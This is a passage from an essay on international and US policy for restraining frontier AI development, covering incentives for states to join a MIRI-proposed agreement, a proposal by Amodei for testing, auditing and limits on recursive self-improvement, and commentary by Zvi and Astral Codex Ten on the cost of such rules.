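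Offering benefits can persuade some states to join when threats would only offend them. MIRI proposes that members of its agreement share supervised computing clusters for socially useful work, and that wealthier members help poorer ones with technical advice and the cost of monitoring. The agreement would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, so that a hostile government would have to offer them more to recruit them. For a state that refuses openly, losing a benefit worth M has the same effect as a penalty of that size, and the condition becomes L + M > B. Withholding a benefit is also less likely to provoke retaliation than imposing a penalty.

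The benefit has to be something the state can't get elsewhere. Free Chinese models already make access to American ones less valuable, but they don't reduce the value of access to a large cluster of chips. Payments can also reward threats. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors, but the arrangement collapsed after American officials accused it in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. A coalition should therefore spread benefits over time and stop them if the state breaks its word. Even then, benefits will do little to sway a government that wants superintelligence more than anything the coalition can offer.

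Leading powers can restrain their own developers by law, which foreign pressure cannot do. In November Amodei proposed American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi agrees with both conditions, but he notes that the big companies already test their models and doubts that rules on testing and auditing would be strong enough to constrain them.

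Basic safety rules would slow American companies only a little, which weakens the usual objection that such a law would hand the lead to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that testing whether a model can attack infrastructure or help make biological weapons costs very little compared with training it. If such rules slowed American companies by 2%, a six-month lead would last 25 years. A real speed limit would slow them much more, and the case for adopting one alone depends on how much Chinese developers would slow down too.

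The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress, but Trump could veto a speed limit, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress could make a limit easier to accept by passing a mild version now and a stricter one that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent. Beijing could read the terms and would have less reason to suspect a trap than it did in Switzerland.
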